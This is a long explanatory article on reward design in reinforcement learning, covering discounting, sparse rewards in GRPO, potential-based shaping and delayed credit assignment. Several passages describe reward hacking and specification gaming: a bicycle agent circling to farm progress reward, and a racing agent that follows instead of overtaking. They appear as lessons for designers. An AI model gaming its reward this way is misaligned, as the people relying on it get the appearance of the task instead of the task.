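# Designing reward functions for reinforcement learning outside games

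## How reinforcement learning uses a score, and why games have one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number, called the reward. The agent acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards, without anyone showing it the right ones. Programs that learned this way have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and many Atari video games. More recently, researchers have used the same method to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write working code.

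In each of those tasks, somebody could write a rule for computing the score before training began. Most of what people want done comes with no such rule. To train an agent to set national climate policy, for example, someone would have to build a score from measurements that arrive late, conflict with one another and depend on much besides the policy. Some researchers think that the difficulty of building such scores limits reinforcement learning outside games more than the learning algorithms, the supply of data or the agent's ability to explore. Judging that claim requires knowing how the score affects learning.

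### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state (the situation it is in), picks an action, and receives a reward and the next state. The reward function computes that reward from what happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards from now until the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1.

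return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

In a game with three rooms, the agent starts in room A, where it can take a coin or walk on to room B. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. From B the agent walks on to room C, where opening a chest gives a reward of 2 and ends the game. Walking between rooms gives no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the coin gives a return of 1 and the chest a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the best policy is to walk on to the chest. With γ = 0.5, the chest's return is only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the best policy is to take the coin. The rooms and rewards are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the discount factor is helping to decide what the agent will do.

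The agent starts without this information. It learns a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state, or from each action in each state. Q-learning, a standard method, moves the estimate for an action towards the reward from that action plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the estimate moves the whole way at once, all estimates begin at zero, and the agent happens to reach the chest on its first trip. The estimate for opening the chest becomes 2. The estimates for walking on from A and from B stay at 0, because the estimates for the next room were still zero when the agent passed through. On the second trip, the estimate for walking on from B rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The estimate for walking on from A does not exceed the value of taking the coin until the third trip, when it reaches 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

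Credit assignment means working out that the decision in room A deserves credit for the chest in room C, and even here it took three trips. The agent also had to find the chest by luck. If it had tried the coin first and then always followed its highest estimate, it would have taken the coin for ever. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by making their agent, DQN, take random actions. DQN learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It began by acting entirely at random, and after the first million frames it still picked one action in ten at random.

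The procedure doesn't check whether the chest was worth having. If the chest held 1 instead of 2, the agent would learn just as reliably to take the coin, so it matters a good deal where the number comes from. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on training models with such rewards, says that a program decides and "not another neural network". A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict human judgements and then serves as the reward function.

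### The reward hypothesis

This approach assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. "Expected" means on average, since chance affects most outcomes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) traces the hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Choosing the number looks easy in simple cases. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, a designer can subtract one point for every step before the exit, so that the shortest route has the highest return.

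*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field. Formal work has shown that the hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) set out to specify in full. Anyone training an agent runs into a different limitation first, which is that the hypothesis states that a suitable number exists but gives no method for finding it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) adds that finding the right reward function may be intractable, and that an agent may be unable to learn even from a correct one if rewarding states are so rare that it never reaches any.

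### What Go and Atari supply

As Mathewson recounts, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo received a reward of 0 for every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Go players had settled long before what counts as winning, but DeepMind still had to decide how to compute the result. Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and rule sets differ in rare cases, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game.

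In an Atari game the score is on the screen, and the reward at each step is the change in the score. DQN played 49 games with the same settings, training a fresh network on each for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. On 29 of the games it passed 75% of a professional tester's score. The feedback in these games is correct even when it comes late, which Mnih and colleagues remark may be thousands of steps after the action.

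Besides providing a score, a game lets an agent restart easily and fail without doing harm. When one attempt ends, the next begins from the opening position. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes how the Atari emulator restarts so exactly that researchers insert a random number of idle actions, up to 30, to keep agents from overfitting to a single opening. An agent can also lose a million games without hurting anyone's health or finances. An agent learning to run a hospital or a power grid by the same method would have to make its early mistakes on patients and customers, or in a simulator that someone had first built and checked.

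### Game scores are human designs too

Even a game's score may need adjusting before an agent can learn from it. Top scores in the Atari set range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), and a learning step size that suits one game would disrupt learning in the other. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, so during training they clipped the rewards by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, and leaving zero unchanged.

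Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping rewards prevents the agent from distinguishing a large gain from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth at least 100 points and eating a pellet 25, but DQN received the same reward for each. Two pellets, worth 50 points, therefore earned it twice the reward of a ghost. (The 2016 paper's own method, Pop-Art, rescales what the network has to predict, so that researchers can use the true scores again.) Clipping often does little harm to the resulting behaviour, but, as the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, an agent trained on clipped rewards is not optimising the original score. Mnih and colleagues could check whether clipping had done damage because they evaluated the agent on the unmodified game, a check that most other tasks don't allow.

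Two later projects that Mathewson discusses needed much more design, although both games have a clear winner. For Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five, OpenAI added up several signals from the game, with weights that Dota experts chose at the start and the team later adjusted "a handful of times". In a comparison run that rewarded only winning and losing, learning was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through. Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress along the track. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow instead of trying to pass, because it could collect that reward without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

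### The verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives a general account of which tasks suit this kind of training. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, which the table applies to four tasks. Apart from the remarks on test coverage, the ratings are not Wei's.

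| Wei's condition | Go | An Atari game | A coding task with tests | National climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, under a fixed rule set | Yes, a higher score | Largely, if the tests capture what the user wanted | No; people disagree about goals, costs and who should bear them |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes, once the game is over | Yes, the score updates during play | Usually seconds to minutes | No; years for emissions, decades for the climate |
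| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Yes, games run in parallel | Yes, emulators run in parallel | Yes, test runs go in parallel | No; one country has one history and no reset |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Yes, the result is exact | Yes, before clipping | Good with ample test coverage, poor with thin coverage | No; recessions, weather and fuel prices also move emissions |
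| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions | No, a game ends in a win or a loss | Yes, points | No by default; yes with credit for each test passed | Many continuous measures, no agreed way to rank on all of them |

Go, the most celebrated of these successes, fails the fifth condition. Wei answers that averaging many pass-or-fail results yields a continuous measure, such as a Go program's win rate over thousands of games. This works only because Go meets the second and third conditions so well, and a task with one slow trial would have no set of results to average.

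The coding column also shows that people can move a task up the table by preparing the check in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but good tests make it quick. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to carry out long tasks at a computer terminal. When the team rewarded only complete success, the many attempts that solved part of a task scored zero, and complete successes were too rare to learn from. The team switched to rewarding the number of individual checks that an attempt passed, which was possible because they had written plenty of checks into the tasks when they created them. A comparable set of tasks, TMax-15k, had too few.

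Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. This weakens the inference considerably, because tasks that are hard to check rarely became popular benchmarks. He also gives no measurements to support the word "proportional." The law is best read as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism. Fast, clean, plentiful checks allow many learning steps, each carrying a lot of signal.

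The climate column has plenty of numbers. A hypothetical agent might set a country's climate policy and earn reward both for lower CO2 and for higher share prices of fossil-fuel companies. Share prices are public, up to date to the second, and undisputed. But Wei's first condition requires agreement on what a good solution is, and a falling share price might mean that the policy is doing harm or that it is working. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of rewards for language models, makes the strong general claim that without a verifiable signal, every reward function is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The risk of reward hacking, where the agent raises the reward without serving the true objective, is then much higher.

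### The bottleneck claim

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reviews what reinforcement learning had mastered before language models took over: board games, video games, solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and cooling data centres. A simulator could represent these tasks, and the reward signal was clear. Silver and Sutton write that such agents never moved from closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended problems with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". Much of the field turned instead to learning from human text, which brought enormous breadth but gave up the agent's ability to discover things for itself.

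The word "seemingly" matters in that sentence because Silver and Sutton think the world is full of usable signals, among which they list climate metrics and stocks. They propose a reward function that selects and combines such signals under a user's guidance.

The history does not clearly show that reward is the limit. The earlier successes had both a clear reward and a simulator in which agents could run trials almost without limit. Real-world tasks have neither, so an agent that fails at them may be failing because it lacks either one. Silver and Sutton do not blame reward alone. They say that today's technology is a sufficient foundation given "appropriately chosen algorithms", and they also ask for better exploration, better models of the world and better ways to estimate value over long periods.

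Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates the RL Problem, which is how an agent can efficiently maximise a given reward, from the Reward Problem, which is where that reward comes from. He argues that the field has spent its effort on the first. In every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, the reward came from humans. He considers this tolerable when humans also program the environment, but nobody programs the real world. If a person has to define a reward function by hand for each new goal there, the labour grows with the number of goals, and he argues that "RL in the real-world will not work". To the objection that researchers should perfect their algorithms on simple rewards first, he replies that nobody can call an algorithm universal if it has succeeded only on rewards its own testers designed.

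Mathewson's argument applies only if the reward is coded by hand, and he lists other ways to get one, including inferring it from expert demonstrations and training a reward model on people's preferences. The argument is a reason to doubt that hand-coding can scale, but it doesn't show that reward is the main limit on any particular task. Dota 2, for example, needed a carefully designed reward, and researchers designed one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a milder claim, that reward design is an important challenge "alongside the capability of the learning algorithm itself". Few people would dispute that, but it doesn't help a team with a fixed budget decide how to spend its next month.

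### What would count as a bottleneck

In a factory, the bottleneck is the machine that limits the whole line, so output rises when that machine speeds up but not when any other does. If the reward is the bottleneck in a given reinforcement learning task, improving it while holding the algorithm, data and computing power fixed should improve results a lot, and improving any of those while holding the reward fixed should improve results little. Results need to be measured separately from the reward, since an agent will tend to do well by the reward it was trained on. For DQN, the separate measure was the unmodified game score.

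*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to this design for language models. It reports scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges answers to open-ended requests. Models trained with an automatic verifier scored 29.9 after training on mathematics prompts and 35.1 after training on a mixture of questions from the web. Replacing the verifier with a reward model, with the same prompts, raised those scores to 34.3 and 47.8. Adding data did not have the same effect, since a model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts scored 30.3. These results fit a reward bottleneck. But once the reward model was in place, the data became the bottleneck. Changing the prompts from mathematics to chat requests raised the score from 34.3 to 61.2, a larger gain than the change of reward had produced on either set of prompts. On tasks with checkable answers, the type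 of reward made little difference.

A weakness of that result is that the judge on AlpacaEval 2 is itself a model of what people like, so it is more like a reward model than a verifier. The problem is worse in climate policy. If the people responsible cannot agree on what a good policy is, they also have no standard for deciding which of two reward functions produced the better policy.

Some failures will also be hard to classify. When an agent has a correct reward but almost never reaches it, one researcher will call that a failure of exploration, and another will say the designer should have given partial credit, as the T1 team did. A fair test of the bottleneck claim has to settle in advance how to classify such cases, because otherwise any failure can be made to fit the claim.

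## Sparse feedback: learning when success is rare

A sparse reward is zero for almost everything the agent tries. In the three-room game, luck was enough for the agent to find the chest because it was only two rooms away. Most tasks take many more steps, and the chance of succeeding by luck shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows.

### How fast luck runs out

Suppose an agent must make ten choices in a row, each from four options with one right answer. It receives a reward of 1 if it gets all ten right and 0 otherwise. An agent choosing at random gets the first choice right one time in 4, the first two right one time in 16, and all ten right one time in 1,048,576 (4¹⁰). At one attempt per second, its first reward would take about twelve days on average. With twenty choices, it would take about 35,000 years.

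The agent does not improve before it receives its first nonzero reward. If every reward so far has been 0 and every estimate began at 0, Q-learning moves each estimate towards 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the estimates stay at 0.

The task becomes easy if the agent receives a reward after each correct choice. Every failed attempt then reveals at least one of the 30 wrong options, so the agent succeeds by its 31st attempt at the latest. The whole improvement, from about a million attempts to 31, comes from the reward function, but whoever wrote that function had to know the ten right choices already.

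### When every answer in a group fails

Unlike an agent that starts by choosing at random, a language model has already learned from a great deal of human text, so it can often solve a problem on some attempts before reinforcement learning begins. On problems it never solves, though, it has the same difficulty as the random agent, because it has no successes to learn from.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models on verifiable rewards, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. Each answer receives a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not, and GRPO compares it with the group's average:

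advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, the average reward is 0.0625, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.9375 and each wrong one has −0.0625. (Many versions also divide these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

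*ThinkPrior* (2026), which proposes a way to pick useful prompts before training, calls these "silent groups". If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, that gives:

| Success rate per answer | Share of groups that are silent |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
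| 99% | 85.1% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model has to write about 1,000 answers for every group it can learn from. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but each would need almost 700 answers for half of them to contain one.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the first success in a group of 16 answers provides almost half of the largest possible signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a prompt's update scales with the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers are correct. This is 0 when no answers are correct, 0.24 when one of 16 is correct, and 0.5, the maximum, when half are correct.

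*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much a model's initial ability matters. Over 1,000 training steps with a pass-or-fail reward, a model's score rose from 66.1 to 72.9 on mazes, but only from 2.4 to 2.5 on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. The reward was equally accurate for both puzzles, but the model almost never earned it on FlowFree.

Prompts can also stop providing a learning signal during training, as the model gets better at them. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn after the set grew to 1,000. The paper's explanation is that training returned to each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, and most stopped producing groups with differing rewards. This is plausible but unmeasured, because the paper did not report the share of groups with identical rewards. *What Broke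 & Why* recommends logging that share from the first step, since learning can stop while the other training statistics still look normal.

A common response is to discard the silent groups and draw other prompts instead. This saves computing power, but the model never trains on the problems that are hardest for it.

### Getting to the first success

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics training problems. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. For their main experiments, the researchers collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and tried several standard remedies.

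An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its choice of words, made its output more and more random without helping it solve more problems. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts did not help either, because the model still had to succeed once to earn any reward. Mixing in easier problems sped up early progress, but the model then levelled off at a lower level than it reached by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward rather than on the rest.

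They had more success when they gave the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint and asked it to finish. They chose the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once. Half of the training problems came with a hint, and the other half were the same problems without one. The model also got better at the problems without hints. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On two sets of competition problems, its accuracy on a single attempt reached up to 58%, against 48% for the original model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the original model had not been through this round of reinforcement learning.

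Qu and colleagues think that practice with a hint helps a model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the hint as it works, and so passes through ideas it could also have reached by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing the hint. It did better on problems with hints and worse on those without, as their explanation predicts.

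Other teams have varied the method. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the openings from correct solutions collected earlier and uses several lengths for each problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the opening to aim for a 50% success rate, where GRPO's signal is strongest. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 attempts, and the adjusted openings made many of the others learnable.

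Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, came to a different conclusion about easier problems. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph from the centre to a named tip. On a graph with ten arms of ten nodes each, a model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under both ordinary training and three methods designed for sparse rewards.

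Two of those methods give credit for individual steps of an answer by finishing the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then comparing the success rates. If none of those completions succeeds, the step gets zero credit, so the supposedly dense reward is as sparse as the original. When Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models write the completions for one of the methods, about half of the steps received some credit, but the model being trained often ended up repeating the same characters.

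Adding smaller graphs, with five arms of five nodes, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm or the reward. Adding even easier graphs did not work. When the mix included two-armed graphs, the model often checked only two arms before answering, which fails when there are ten. But a mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which size would help.

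Easier problems probably help when they teach a procedure that the hard problem needs, which would explain why the two results differ. The same procedure solves five-armed and ten-armed stars, but two mathematics problems may have little in common. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem held back progress on the hard one much more than a closely related one did. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one puzzle and one small model, and they acknowledge that the right difficulty is often hard to identify in other tasks.

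These experiments count against the strongest version of the bottleneck claim. The researchers kept the same correct reward and got their gains from better starting points or better training problems. However, Qu and colleagues needed human solutions to provide the hints. As in the ten-choice task, someone who knew part of the solution had to supply it, and the reward is another way to do that.

### Reward shaping

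Reward shaping adds reward for partial progress to the task reward. The T1 team's credit for each check passed served the same purpose, and *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* recommends partial credit for puzzles like FlowFree. But the extra reward may change which policy is best, so that the agent learns to collect it instead of finishing the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a type of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward:

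bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. To see why, take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final state s_T, and add up the bonuses, discounting each one for delay as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

= −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

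= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the last term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's choices cannot affect its starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

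The three-room game shows how this can speed up learning. With γ = 0.9, let the potentials be 0 for room A, 1 for room B, 2 for room C and 0 once the game is over. Walking from A to B now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and walking from B to C earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Opening the chest earns its usual 2 plus a bonus of 0 − 2, for a total of 0. The return for going to the chest is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62, exactly as before, and the coin is still worth 1. The bonuses give the agent the chest's reward early, then cancel it when the agent opens the chest. Because the agent now gets some reward on its first step, its estimate for walking on from A overtakes the coin's value on the second trip instead of the third.

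Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving an agent these bonuses leads to the same updates as starting its value estimates at the potentials instead of at zero. This shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are worth reaching. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change the best policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy in some environments, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number. Their guarantee is that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, not that the agent will find it, and if the original reward was wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. The standard guarantee also requires the potentials to stay fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* covers many newer methods that adjust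 the bonus as the agent learns, which need further conditions to keep the guarantee.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with only a penalty for falling over as feedback. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv partly attributed the slow learning to the sparse feedback.

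Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent the harder task of balancing while riding to a particular place. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, but it learned to ride in circles. According to the blogger FF in *Reward Shaping* (2021), this happened because there was no penalty for riding away from the goal.

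Suppose, for illustration, that the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away would earn it 1,000 points for progress. A loop that takes it 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back earns 30 points per lap, so after 34 laps it has 1,020 points and can keep circling for more.

A potential-based bonus closes this loophole. If the potential of a position is minus its distance from the goal, then without discounting, riding away subtracts exactly as much reward as riding closer added, and a full lap adds up to zero. With discounting, the amounts at each step differ, but the total is still the same for every route because the sum telescopes. Randløv and Alstrøm's idea that closeness to the goal matters was sensible, but their bonus needed a matching penalty for moving away.

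### Two methods from before language models

Agents can also learn from sparse rewards without hints added to the reward. Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by relabelling a failed attempt as a success at a different goal, as Prakash and Buvanesh describe it. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to a target and the puck stops 20 centimetres to the left. The attempt failed, but it shows how to push a puck to the place where it stopped. The method stores the attempt a second time with that place as the target and a reward for reaching it. After enough relabelled attempts, the agent knows how to reach many places, including the original targets.

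Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, became known for its results on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb ladders, jump over gaps and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. DQN, which did well on many other Atari games, scored zero. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the emulator to that moment, and explores at random from there, so it never has to repeat the difficult opening by luck. Afterwards, it trains a policy that can repeat its best runs when the game is less predictable. It averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

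Go-Explore's original method requires the ability to return to an earlier state at will. This is easy for a language model working on a mathematics problem, because the state is just the text so far. Qu and colleagues use this in their hints, which start the model partway through a solution. A coding agent can often restore a saved copy of its files. A robot needs someone to put the objects back, and nobody can return a patient or a national economy to an earlier state outside a simulator. A later version of Go-Explore instead trains the agent to find its own way back, but it still needs a great many attempts.

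Hindsight Experience Replay doesn't need to restore anything, but every failure has to count as success at some other goal that people can state and check. Puck positions meet this condition, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually doesn't, because nobody knows which problem, if any, it answers correctly. Climate policy falls in between. A policy that aimed to cut emissions by 40% and achieved 15% could serve as an example of how to achieve 15%, but a country can produce only a few such examples in a generation, and a recession, rather than the policy, might have caused the cut.

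### What a denser reward costs

When restarts and relabelling are unavailable, designers usually have to make the reward denser, which can backfire even when the extra reward looks reasonable. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that rewarding more of a task's steps could lower the agent's success rate, so a reward's density does not reliably predict how hard the task will be.

Partial credit can cause trouble in GRPO as well. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so it can reinforce a wrong answer that is less bad than the others. If three wrong answers score −1 and a fourth, also wrong, scores −0.4, the average is −0.85 and the fourth has an advantage of +0.45. Training will make that wrong answer more likely. This may help if the answer is closer to being right, but if it scored higher for some other reason, such as a neater layout, the model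 is learning the wrong thing.

A designer needs to know much less to write a sparse reward than a dense one. Randløv noted that the person training the bicycle agent only had to know which outcomes were good and which to avoid, not the right move in any situation. Every term that makes the reward denser depends on the designer's opinion about how to reach a good outcome, and the agent may earn that term's reward in ways the designer did not foresee.

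Suppose the climate agent earned reward only when the country reached net-zero emissions. The meaning of the reward would be clear, but the agent might never receive it. A designer could add rewards for each wind farm built, each coal plant closed and each electric car sold, which would give the agent feedback every month. But each of these rewards relies on a guess about what lowers emissions. An electric car reduces emissions less if it runs on coal power, and closing a coal plant does little if the country then imports coal power from its neighbour.

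If the designer turns these guesses into potentials, wrong ones will slow the agent down without changing which policy is best. The share-price term cannot have this protection, because the people who included it want higher share prices as a goal in itself. A potential-based bonus adds the same total to every policy, so it can help the agent reach its existing goals but cannot add higher share prices to them.

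## Delayed feedback: learning when results come years later

A reward can be delayed, sparse or both. A climate agent rewarded only for reaching net zero faces both problems, because it has to wait decades for a reward it may never get. A slot machine with a one-in-a-million jackpot gives a sparse reward without delay, because it pays as soon as the reels stop. A pension fund pays out every month, but each payment depends on decisions made decades earlier, so the reward is frequent but delayed. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confuses delay with sparsity.

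They also suggest a way to tell exploration failures from credit assignment failures. Exploration has to find the first successes. If the agent still doesn't learn once its experience contains enough of them, the problem is credit assignment. A fair test of the bottleneck claim needs a rule like this, although nobody yet knows how many successes are enough.

### Why a late reward is hard to trace

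Suppose action A is worth 1 point more than action B, but N other events also change the total before the agent receives it. Each event adds or subtracts an independent random amount with a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of N. If the agent tries each action n times and compares the average totals, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2N/n). For the true difference of 1 point to be twice the standard error, n must be 8N.

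| Other events before the reward | Tries needed of each action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 100 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 |

Action A is as good in the last row as in the first, but the agent needs 10,000 times as many tries, only because more happens between the action and its result. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that a single action often accounts for a small part of the variation in returns, and that most of the rest comes from what happens afterwards.

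Many methods handle delayed feedback by giving the most credit to the most recent actions. This works badly when the decisive action came early and the later ones made no difference. For example, if emissions fell because of one government's building regulations, these methods would give most of the credit to a new government that took office a month before the fall.

### What discounting does to a late reward

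The discount factor limits how much later events disturb the estimates, but it also shrinks the distant rewards the agent is supposed to learn from. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%, so it would have to be more than 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count equally.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. If the climate agent acts once a year, a reward 30 years away keeps 74% of its weight at γ = 0.99. If it acts once a day, the same reward is almost 11,000 steps away and keeps less than one part in 10⁴⁷. A designer who switches from yearly to daily decisions without changing γ has told the agent to ignore the climate. Raising γ restores the weight of the later years, but it also lets in all the random events along the way. (How much later years should count is a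 political choice as well.)

### Passing credit back through the steps

Monte Carlo methods wait until an episode ends and then average complete returns, so they are subject to the full variance in the table. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the family that includes Q-learning, uses its estimate for the next state in place of the complete return. If the agent already has an accurate estimate of the average return from room C, it can evaluate the decision to walk there without waiting for what happens afterwards.

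The drawback is bias, because the next estimate is wrong at first. In the three-room game, credit for the chest reached room A on the third trip only because each estimate moved all the way to its target at once. In practice, estimates move a small part of the way, so that one lucky result doesn't overwrite everything. If they move a tenth of the way, the chest's estimate is 0.2 after the first trip. On the second trip, the estimate for walking on from B becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. On the third, the estimate for walking on from A becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.00162, a thousandth of its correct value of 1.62. Each extra room would make this first estimate about ten times smaller. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

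TD also assumes that the state includes everything that matters for the future. For example, an agent may need a key to open a door later. If its description of the state leaves out whether it has the key, it will estimate the same value with and without the key, so picking up the key gets no credit.

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, tries to remove the delay altogether. It trains a neural network to predict an episode's total return after each step, and then pays the agent the change in that prediction. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for opening a door, and the network's predictions run as follows:

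| Step | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the key | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wanders about | 0.7 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The new rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward, but half of the total now arrives when the agent picks up the key. If the last prediction is wrong, a final correction makes up the difference. Every episode therefore keeps its original return, and the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it leaves the original late reward in place, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that learning can still be exponentially slow.

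One test of RUDDER had 20 steps, of which only the first two mattered. The right opening lost 50 points immediately but earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately. RUDDER's advantage over TD and reward shaping grew exponentially with the delay. Results on Atari were much closer. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, gave higher final scores on 29 of 52 games, and PPO alone did better on the other 23. The gains were larger on four games that RUDDER's developers chose for their delayed rewards, which fits the method's purpose but is a small sample.

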